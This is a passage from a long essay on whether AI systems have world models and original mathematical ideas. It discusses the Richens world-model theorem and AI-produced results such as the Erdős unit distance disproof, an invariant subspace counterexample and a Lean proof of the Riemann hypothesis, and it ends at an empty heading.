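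His stronger point is that there are methods in between. A network can learn from ordinary text to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. LeCun's full proposal also requires records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Dubois estimates that about $10^9$ such records exist, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text on the internet, so data may be as much of an obstacle as architecture for systems that learn from action.

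### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. This limits Rodney Brooks's idea that a robot could act intelligently without such a model.

They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Each is the probability $p$ that taking a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.

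The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must complete in order, and a goal can offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer". The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate $\hat p$ of each transition probability $p$, with an error limited by

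$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

The limit on the error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot might face a stiff drawer that opens on 30% of pulls. It must press a green or red button and then pull the drawer 100 times, closing it after each success. If it presses green, its goal is to open the drawer at most $k$ times. If it presses red, its goal is to open it more than $k$ times. After that, chance determines whether it succeeds, so it should choose the button with the more likely outcome.

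| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 84% | red |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | red |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | green |
| 35 | 88% | 12% | green |

As $k$ rises, the best possible robot switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at $k=30$. An observer can infer from this switch that the drawer opens about 30% of the time, without asking the robot for a probability or looking inside it. The observer can recover the whole world model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

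Each pull counts as two sub-goals, and the choice of button is one more, so 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201. With $\delta=0$, the formula limits the error to about 0.046. Even a much worse robot, whose chance of success is only guaranteed to be half the best possible, must switch somewhere between $k=28$ and $k=32$, because switching earlier or later would mean accepting a bet with less than half the chance of the alternative.

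The result depends on goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need a world model if it only has to reach the right state on its next move. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But they had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model will learn one.

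The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information, but it doesn't locate that information inside a network, where it could be spread across many heuristics. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses the information. The agent doesn't need to know about rare events, either. If the drawer broke on one pull in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 201 would be about three times that probability, so the agent could treat the drawer as unbreakable.

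*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 extension of the 2025 theorem, relaxes some of the assumptions. It covers environments that the agent can't fully see, and needs only goals built from two different sub-goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, an earlier paper by Richens and Everitt (2024), proves that agents that continue to do well when the environment itself changes must know what causes what, which is more than the 2025 theorem requires. For example, if a lamp and a fan in a house always come on together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing whether one switches on the other, as long as the wiring stays the same.

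None of this proves that current language models have world models. To apply the theorem to one, somebody would have to show that it reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps in a particular environment, and the conclusion would hold only for that environment. An agent that can reliably complete any task in a large body of software must contain a good model of that software, but it may have no model of physical objects such as drawers.

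The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned. If a system trained on text could reliably achieve goals that take many steps in a kitchen, it would have to contain a model of the kitchen, regardless of what text is said to leave out. Browning and LeCun's argument is therefore in effect a prediction that no system trained on text will reliably achieve such goals.

### Models that also see, run code and act

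Browning and LeCun wrote about systems trained on language alone, but today's leading models also learn from images, from running code and from rewards for completing tasks. Images helped early on. Sutskever recalled that GPT-4 solved about 20% of the problems in a school mathematics competition from the text alone and 40% when it could also see the diagrams. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself given enough video, 3D simulation and other data beyond text.

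Visual perception was still the main source of the leading models' errors on easy questions in November 2026, even though images had been added to their training. The models may still have seen too few images, with too little detail. LeCun would blame the training method. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun thinks systems trained to predict discrete tokens don't understand the world, and that he doesn't think predicting pixels is the answer either. The perception errors fit both explanations.

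Running code does more to answer Sutton. When a model writes a program and runs it, the result depends on what the program does, regardless of what people would have said about it. Training that rewards working programs therefore teaches a model about consequences, at least inside a computer. It is much harder to collect as much data on physical consequences, because a robot can't try to load a washing machine a million times overnight.

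LeCun's claims about language models and the physical world are now too strong. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (*AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could control a simulated humanoid and succeed in most of its attempts at household and workshop tasks. It is unclear how much of that ability came from text, because the model also learned from images and the tests don't separate the two. To measure Sutskever's exchange rate between text and other training data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, images and action, then compare their performance on the same physical tasks.

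## Was the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture an original idea?

Mathematicians can check every line of a proof and search the literature for anything similar, so a proof is good evidence about originality, even if it shows little about whether a model understands physical things.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nine mathematicians then studied the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof, followed by a signed comment from each of the nine.

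The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among $n$ points in a plane. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a better arrangement and came to believe that nobody could improve on it much. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Noga Alon, one of the nine, thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Many papers had brought little improvement, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

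### Twelve steps of length 5

In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, there are 12 steps of length 5. Four run along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight are diagonal, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3). So nearly every point in a large grid has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, so its $n$ points have about $6n$ unit distances instead of $2n$.

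The number 12 comes from factorising 25. The step (3, 4) can be written as $3+4i$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Numbers of the form $a+bi$, with $a$ and $b$ whole, are called Gaussian integers. The squared length of a step is its number multiplied by the mirror image $a-bi$, so $(3+4i)(3-4i)=25$. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Choosing $2+i$ or $2-i$ twice and multiplying the choices gives a step of squared length $25=5\times5$. The possible results are $3+4i$, $5$ and $3-4i$, and rotating each by multiples of 90° gives 12 steps.

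Using different primes gives more steps. Since $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$, multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step of squared length $65=5\times13$. There are four such products, including $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$, and turning them by right angles gives 16 steps in total. Each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps.

More primes also mean longer steps, which need a larger grid. At the best trade-off, the number of unit distances grows like

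$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. To refute him, someone had to find arrangements of ever more points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter had proved in 1984 that $\delta$ can't exceed 1/3.

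### Four billion choices from one prime

OpenAI's paper *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026) replaces the Gaussian integers with number systems taken from larger number fields. A number field consists of the fractions, some roots of polynomial equations, such as $\sqrt5$ or $i$, and all the numbers that arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for numbers of the form $a+bi$. Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used number systems of higher and higher degree.

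An example from the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues shows the advantage of using a larger number system. In the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair of factors, $(10+i)(10-i)$, which gives two choices. If the number system also contains the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, the same prime splits into 32 pairs, which give $2^{32}$ choices, more than four billion.

In these systems, however, the factors are usually ideals, which are collections of numbers that behave like factors, rather than single numbers. The ideals fall into a finite number of classes, $h$, called the class number. Let $f$ be half the degree of the field, and suppose that $t$ primes split as far as possible. There are then $2^{tf}$ choices of ideal, and at least $2^{tf}/h$ of them must belong to the same class. The ratio of any two ideals in the same class comes from a single number. Dividing that number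 by its mirror image gives a step of length 1, just as $(2+i)/(2-i)=(3+4i)/5$ does in the Gaussian integers.

The next task is to find points that these steps connect. Changing the sign of $\sqrt5$ in a number that contains it moves the number elsewhere in the plane, and five square roots give 32 choices of signs. In the fields that the model chose, a number of length 1 under one choice of signs has length 1 under all of them. The model took the numbers with a fixed denominator that stay within a certain distance of a centre under every choice, and plotted them under just one. Because the steps are short under every choice, adding a step to a number in the collection often enough gives another number in the collection.

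If the class number is at most $H^f$ for some constant $H$, the counts are

$$n\le e^{Bf},\qquad \nu\ge\tfrac12\,n\,e^{\gamma f/2},\qquad \gamma=t\log2-\log H$$

where $\nu$ is the number of unit distances and $B$ is another constant. The first inequality means that $f$ is at least $(\log n)/B$. Putting this into the second gives

$$\nu\ge\tfrac12\,n^{1+\gamma/(2B)}$$

This refutes the conjecture as long as $\gamma$ is positive, which means that the choices multiply faster than the class number cuts them down.

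The proof therefore needs fields of arbitrarily high degree in which the same primes split and the class number does not grow too fast. Number theorists already knew how to construct such fields. A theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s yields infinite class field towers, in which each field contains the one below. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split in every field of a tower. In the model's answer, its own version of this argument is labeled standard.

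The original proof gave no value for $\delta$, while the simplified proof gives about $6\times10^{-38}$. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Will Sawin (2026) then sharpened every step and reached 0.014114. A rough calculation suggests that even with this value, the new arrangements overtake Erdős's grid only when $n$ has more than $10^{20}$ digits. That is too many points to draw, but the conjecture was about what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

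### What the model did alone

Another AI wrote the model's prompt, which defined the problem and asked for a complete answer. The prompt didn't say whether the conjecture was true or mention number fields, but it said that partial progress would not count. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

OpenAI published the model's full final answer, which gives the whole argument in about three pages. An AI grader rated the argument as very likely correct before any person had studied it. OpenAI's researchers then checked and rewrote it with AI help, and outside number theorists confirmed it.

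People later simplified the model's proof. The model had used many primes, but Sawin noticed that high powers of a single prime are enough. Victor Wang suggested a tower that is easier to describe. In hindsight, Alon and colleagues find the model's route "unnecessarily subtle". But the central step, letting the degree grow, was already in the model's answer, so the model deserves the credit for it.

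It is harder to know how the model reached the disproof. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a tidied summary of its reasoning, not the raw record. In this account, the model tries a series of constructions, estimates how many unit distances each would give, and drops those that give too few, such as adding up subsets of arbitrary unit steps, which gives only about $n\log n$. It turns to number fields after reasoning that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree. At one point it considers a tower in which a fixed prime keeps splitting, which is close to the final idea, but it does not identify a ready-made theorem and spends many pages on a different approach. If the summary is faithful, the model seems to have worked through ideas as a mathematician would on scratch paper, rather than looking up an answer or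 trying every possibility.

OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and this was the success it announced. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Her warning is relevant to how often a model has ideas like this, but not to whether this one was original.

### How hard was it to think of?

Arul Shankar is the most enthusiastic of the nine. He writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", and he calls the proof very human, though extremely ingenious. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the argument, found it "quite clever and natural". He says it is the first result an AI produced autonomously that excites him in itself, not just as a sign of what is coming. Alon calls it an outstanding achievement.

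Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had put this one on a top-ten list only a month before. He was a little less surprised when he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He thinks people missed it because a good mathematician was unlikely to do all that it required, which was to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, believe that other number fields could help, and know enough class field theory. He also thinks AI often does well by persevering where a person would give up, with "superhuman levels of patience" and a vast range of techniques.

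Finding the disproof took more than patience, because the obvious generalisation fails. Sawin shows that taking more and more points from any single number field of the right kind gives Erdős's bound again. Someone who tried a few fields would conclude that the choice of field makes no difference, and would have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He adds that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His experience is the best evidence in the companion paper that the step was difficult, because he was an expert who was already looking for a counterexample in number fields.

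Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had assembled a month earlier to look for one and had worked for as long as they later spent on the model's proof. But she also says nobody had any reason to assemble them. Asking them to find a counterexample would have told them that the conjecture was false.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, tries to put a size on hints like that. He imagines giving experts the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ bits and the reconstruction then takes time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

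$$2^k+t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" seems to be a one-bit hint, but Gowers counts it as more because almost everyone expected a proof. If an expert had put the chance that the conjecture was false at one in 16, for example, the hint would be worth four bits. After that, he thinks, it is natural to see the grid as Gaussian integers and try other number systems. Sawin suggested to him that a further useful hint would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

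The total seems fairly short to Gowers. He compares it with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-complete solution of a sister problem about how few different distances $n$ points can have between them. He guesses that their proof would need quite a bit more help because it contained several surprising ideas, though he admits that he is speculating wildly. He also says he would have recommended the disproof without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

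Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. Bloom says the disproof shows that deep number theory is more relevant to such problems than anyone suspected, but he complains that it supplies no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof would probably have required.

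### Where it falls in Boden's scheme

In Margaret Boden's terms, the disproof is historically new, since nobody had found a counterexample before. It is combinational because it applies class field towers to plane geometry, and exploratory because it extends a construction by Erdős.

Whether the disproof is also transformational depends on how large a change of rule has to be to count. Erdős kept the field and varied the primes, and the model did the reverse. Shankar says that this changes the paradigm of the old proof "quite a bit", but also that the reversal is familiar in some parts of number theory and that using a tower of fields was the less common move. The model changed a method for building examples but kept the existing concepts of distance and number field, whereas Kekulé changed what chemists meant by an organic molecule. The disproof is therefore a small transformation at most.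 Researchers at the van der Schaar Lab reserve the term for revising the formulation of the problem, and the disproof doesn't meet that definition because the model answered exactly the question in its prompt.

Sendhil Mullainathan, the MIT computer scientist who worked on the planetary-orbit experiment, reaches a similar conclusion. He regards the disproof as a real conceptual advance, and says the model didn't find it by simple brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. But he thinks the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and he doesn't see the disproof as the kind of leap that Einstein made. Philip Ball reported his view in *Nature* in September 2026, and 张 (2026) summarises it for Chinese readers in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

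### The objection that it only recombined known ideas

Aschieri argues in *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence* that the AI created no fundamentally new concepts and only combined existing techniques, though with impressive sophistication. Castelvecchi (2026) says much the same about AI systems in general at the time in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, but reports that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought.

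The description is accurate. All the main ingredients were in print, and Wood complains that the model's paper failed to cite some closely related work. Mathematicians assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know it and had the idea independently, but they can't assume that about a model trained on the literature. However, the nine found nothing in the literature that used these ingredients to construct a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.

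However, if combining known ideas doesn't count as original, very little published mathematics is original. Erdős's 1946 bound combined a square grid with facts about sums of two squares that number theorists had known for generations. Other mathematicians had already applied class field towers to error-correcting codes and sphere packing, which is the same kind of step the model took, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Litt names two celebrated modern results, Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, as short, clever arguments of the same kind. Even Guth and Katz adapted a method that Dvir had used.

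The word "only" also understates the difficulty of choosing what to combine. A mathematician who knows 1,000 techniques can pick three of them in more than 166 million ways, and nearly all of those combinations are useless. 4gravitons' *Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post written before the disproof, describes human scientific ideas as recombinations too, which scientists filter using judgement built up over a career. The post expresses doubt that models can learn this judgement from text, since scientists rarely write down where their ideas come from. On this problem, at least, the model had enough of this judgement to succeed where Tsimerman had stopped.

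A more reasonable standard would require a new concept or theory that other people could use on their own problems. Litt's sense is that most well-known open problems need new theory and can't be solved by a clever argument, so the distinction matters in practice. The model's proof would fail this test, as would most good mathematics papers. Ideals, which the proof depends on throughout, would pass, because Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind had to invent them before anyone could factorise properly in these number systems.

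## Do the later AI results in mathematics and physics contain new concepts?

The unit distance disproof answered an old question without giving mathematicians a new concept to use elsewhere. Over the next six months, AI systems settled much more famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. But a single clever example or a very long calculation can settle a famous problem, so a problem's fame doesn't show that its solution contains new ideas.

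### A map, a sphere and a fluid

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps whose formulas are polynomials. One such map sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches area near each point, is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&2y\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=1$$

Polynomials can also undo this map, since an output $(u,v)$ must have come from $(u-v^2,\,v)$. Keller conjectured that polynomials can undo every map whose determinant is a nonzero constant.

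In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It consists of three polynomials in three variables, with a determinant of −2. The monkfrom.earth blog post *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* explains that the map sends three different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. Anyone with an algebra program can check this, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

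The counterexample is new and valuable, but it is a single object. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the post announcing it was 216 characters long, which is enough for a formula but too short for a theory. The unit distance disproof at least included an argument for why its arrangements work.

In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means one can do calculus with complex numbers consistently across the whole sphere. This time there was an argument to read, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he wrote using Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the six-sphere was in some sense the simplest shape for which nobody knew whether such a structure existed. He also called the paper "so poorly written", a complaint about its explanation rather than its theorem.

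The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it can. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the blow-up, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the result. Mathematicians already had related ideas. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that, hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

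OpenAI's result has both a written proof and a Lean proof, so anyone looking for new concepts in it also has to decide which one to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean check therefore covers the theorem but not the written proof.

### A five-page counterexample

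The invariant subspace problem is a better place to look for an idea, because the whole solution fits on five pages. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. A Hilbert space here extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator is a rule that moves the points of the space around, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a length by more than some fixed factor.

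The answer is yes in any finite number of dimensions from two up, with complex numbers as coordinates, because every operator maps some line into itself. With infinitely many coordinates, an operator may have no such line. One example is the shift, which sends $(x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)$ to $(0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$. But the sequences that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, since shifting one of them gives another. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no invariant subspace in more general spaces, where angles need not be defined, but the question stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

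On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, outlines the construction. It uses nilpotent operators, which send every vector to zero when applied enough times, on finite-dimensional spaces of growing size. It joins copies of the same block with small perturbations and takes the limit.

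A toy version shows why one might do this. Suppose that an operator moves $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to zero, and that a second copy does the same with $a'$ and $b'$:

$$a\to b\to 0,\qquad a'\to b'\to 0$$

The first copy is an invariant subspace because nothing leaves it. Now change one arrow, so that $b$ goes to a small multiple of $a'$ instead of to zero:

$$a\to b\to \varepsilon a'\to \varepsilon b'\to 0$$

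The first copy now leaks into the second, so it is no longer invariant. The second copy is still invariant, so one would join two copies of the new four-step block with a smaller leak and repeat the process. If the leaks shrink fast enough, the operators converge.

The toy version fails, though, because if every leak runs from the end of one copy to the start of the next, the limit is one endless chain, and everything after its first link is an invariant subspace, as it is for the shift. Claude's couplings have to be subtle enough that no candidate subspace is invariant. The paper proves this by assuming that an invariant subspace exists and deriving a contradiction.

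Claude had earlier work to draw on. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had released in October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator $T$ if every operator that commutes with $T$ maps the subspace into itself. Two operators commute if the order in which they act makes no difference. Ruling out hyperinvariant subspaces is easier than ruling out all invariant subspaces, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace can still have ordinary invariant ones.

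OpenAI's operator does have them, and a line of algebra shows why. The construction separates its blocks using projections that commute with $T$. Let $P$ be one of these projections. A vector $x$ lies in its range when $Px=x$, and then

$$Tx=T(Px)=P(Tx)$$

so $Tx$ lies in the range as well, and the range is an invariant subspace. To solve the full problem, Claude had to get rid of the commuting projections, and it replaced them with the small couplings. It had a proof by 14 November. A mathematician who read a colleague's paper, saw which feature blocked the stronger theorem and found a substitute for it would get credit for an original idea.

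Humans seem to have played a small part. According to the paper, an internal research model found the proof, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The model relied more on earlier work than on these researchers, but the most immediate source was another AI's work.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reran the 3,753-line Lean proof through three separate checkers, and all accepted it. The Lean version differs slightly from the paper. For instance, it reaches the operator through a weaker kind of limit, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. The paper is only five pages long, so people can check such differences themselves. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step account of what he calls the coupled-block construction.

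### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product over all primes, so the function holds information about how the primes are spread out. These formulas work only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to other complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion can't be off by more than about 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion.

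AI systems worked towards a proof in stages. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%, relying heavily on earlier human work. In October an OpenAI manuscript ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a large family of similar functions. The proof was released without a paper and has about 17 million lines of Lean, some 4,500 times as many as the invariant subspace proof.

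The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Torres matches their checks to four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted a week earlier. Buzzard wanted to know if the theorem written in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, if the code runs without errors, if that theorem is the one it establishes, and if it succeeds only because of a bug in Lean. Satisfactory answers to all four establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why.

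Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Reading one line of the code per second, without stopping to think, would take about 590 days at eight hours a day.

Specialists have looked at parts of the Riemann proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao, on a first look, saw much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a web of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. Tao ranks recent AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they are. He considers a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, readable, a new Navier–Stokes argument readable but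 incomplete, and the Riemann proof the least digested.

This breadth may only mean that Claude combined known theorems on a scale no person could manage. But the code may also contain an important concept that nobody has noticed, perhaps as a definition with an uninformative name, millions of lines into the code. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what new ideas in the proof could lead to. Scott Aaronson expects distilling them to take years.

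A search for new concepts could start with the definitions, which a Lean file states explicitly. A program could list the new ones and count how many later steps depend on each. A definition that thousands of lemmas depend on would be worth examining. This method might still miss an idea that the code uses repeatedly without naming it. Alpöge bets that most of the proof is unnecessary, in which case it could be shortened.

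AI can also help people read long arguments. On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in the proof. Finding a gap is easier than finding a concept, but both require following the argument.

Even if the Riemann proof turns out to contain a new concept, it may be hard to tell whether it came from Alpöge or Claude, because Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis is a far more important problem, but without a record of who suggested what, the five-page counterexample is much better evidence that a model can have an original idea.

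### Searching the October release for new tools

People have begun to search the readable proofs for ideas. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of these groups, chosen because the problems are prominent, and looked for "instruments", meaning lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that might be useful beyond the theorem they were made for. An AI read each group, usually picked out up to three candidates, traced their role in the proof and compared them with earlier work. It then labelled each candidate new, a new combination, incremental or unclear.

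The result on hyperinvariant subspaces, which Claude later adapted, was labelled "new". Part of its argument resembles a puzzle in which everyone at a round table holds a whole number lower than their left neighbour's. This is impossible, because after one full turn the first person's number would have to be lower than itself. In OpenAI's proof, a hyperinvariant subspace would attach a whole number to almost every point of a system that keeps circulating, and those numbers would have to keep falling in the same impossible way.

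Another example is the problem of how many colours are needed to paint every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of more than 1,500 points that needs at least five. OpenAI's proof that five are not enough shows that if any painting with a given number of colours exists, however irregular, then so does a more regular one that mathematicians can analyse with averages. The only finite network the proof needs is the Moser spindle, which has seven points and has been known since the 1960s. Xie classes this transfer from irregular paintings to regular ones as new.

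Many other tools in these results are old theorems applied to problems where they had not been used before. To prove that Thompson's group F lacks a property called amenability, OpenAI's model used a 1983 theorem about maps that have no approximate fixed points. The unit distance disproof was original in the same way.

The best sign that a technique is a real contribution is that someone uses it again. Xie reports one case, which concerns circuits made of AND and OR gates. OpenAI had proved that certain circuits of depth three, meaning that signals pass through at most three gates, must be very large. Xie combined a lemma from that proof with standard methods to get a bound for every fixed depth $D\ge3$. The number of gates needed for inputs of length $n$ is at least

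$$2^{\Omega_D\left((n\log n/\log\log n)^{1/(D-1)}\right)}$$

where $\Omega_D$ hides a constant factor that depends on $D$. The classic bound from the 1980s lacks the factor $\log n/\log\log n$, so the numerical gain is small. The new application is also close to the original one. Claude's use of OpenAI's hyperinvariant construction is a more striking case of reuse, since it settled a famous problem.

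In Xie's labels, "new" means that the AI reader found no precedent, and for some entries the reader relied partly on what it already knew instead of doing a fresh search. OpenAI's manuscripts also leave out relevant work. For example, a summary of the model's reasoning about charged particles cites an earlier paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the finished manuscript never mentions it. So some of the apparently new instruments may have precedents that nobody has spotted yet.

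### Solving problems and building theories

Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in the early 2010s. Perfectoid spaces let number theorists translate hard problems into a setting where they are easier, and others have since used them for many purposes of their own. A theory of this kind is the clearest thing missing from the AI results so far.

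The apparent lack of a new theory is weaker evidence that the systems can't produce one than it may seem. Xie looked for devices inside individual proofs, in a tenth of the release, within weeks of its appearance. Mathematicians often take years to recognise a theory as important. OpenAI was also using its systems to settle specific questions, for which a theory is useful only if it leads to an answer.

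Timothy Gowers, who compared the unit distance disproof with human work, described the division between problem-solvers and theory-builders in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* and defended the problem-solvers. He argued that the important ideas in a field like combinatorics are often general principles that people learn from proofs and apply elsewhere, even if nobody states them as major theorems. By that standard, the tame paintings and the coupled blocks could count as new ideas, though it won't be clear how general they are until people use them elsewhere.

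People also still chose the problems. Keller, Riemann and others had posed these questions decades or centuries earlier, and the questions' fame suggested that answers would matter. Someone building a new theory usually has to judge what is worth defining before others have recognized its importance. The 2026 results give little evidence about whether AI systems can do this.

The mathematician David Bessis argues that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems. On this view, the Riemann proof has so far produced very little understanding, while the invariant subspace proof began to produce some as soon as Badea could explain it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they say that something counts as a proof only if it is shareable and intelligible and gives people insight.

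Bessis has a good point about why people do mathematics. A bare "yes" to the Riemann hypothesis adds little to what number theorists already expected, and many had been proving theorems that assumed it. But understanding is a poor test of whether a proof contains new concepts. If someone extracts a beautiful idea from Alpöge's code in 2030, the idea will have been there since 2026. De Toffoli and Duede's definition also excludes a lot if it requires a single person to follow the whole argument, including the classification of finite simple groups, which people completed without AI and which fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Specialists did understand the main ideas of the classification and could teach them to each other, which nobody can yet do for the Riemann proof.

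### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

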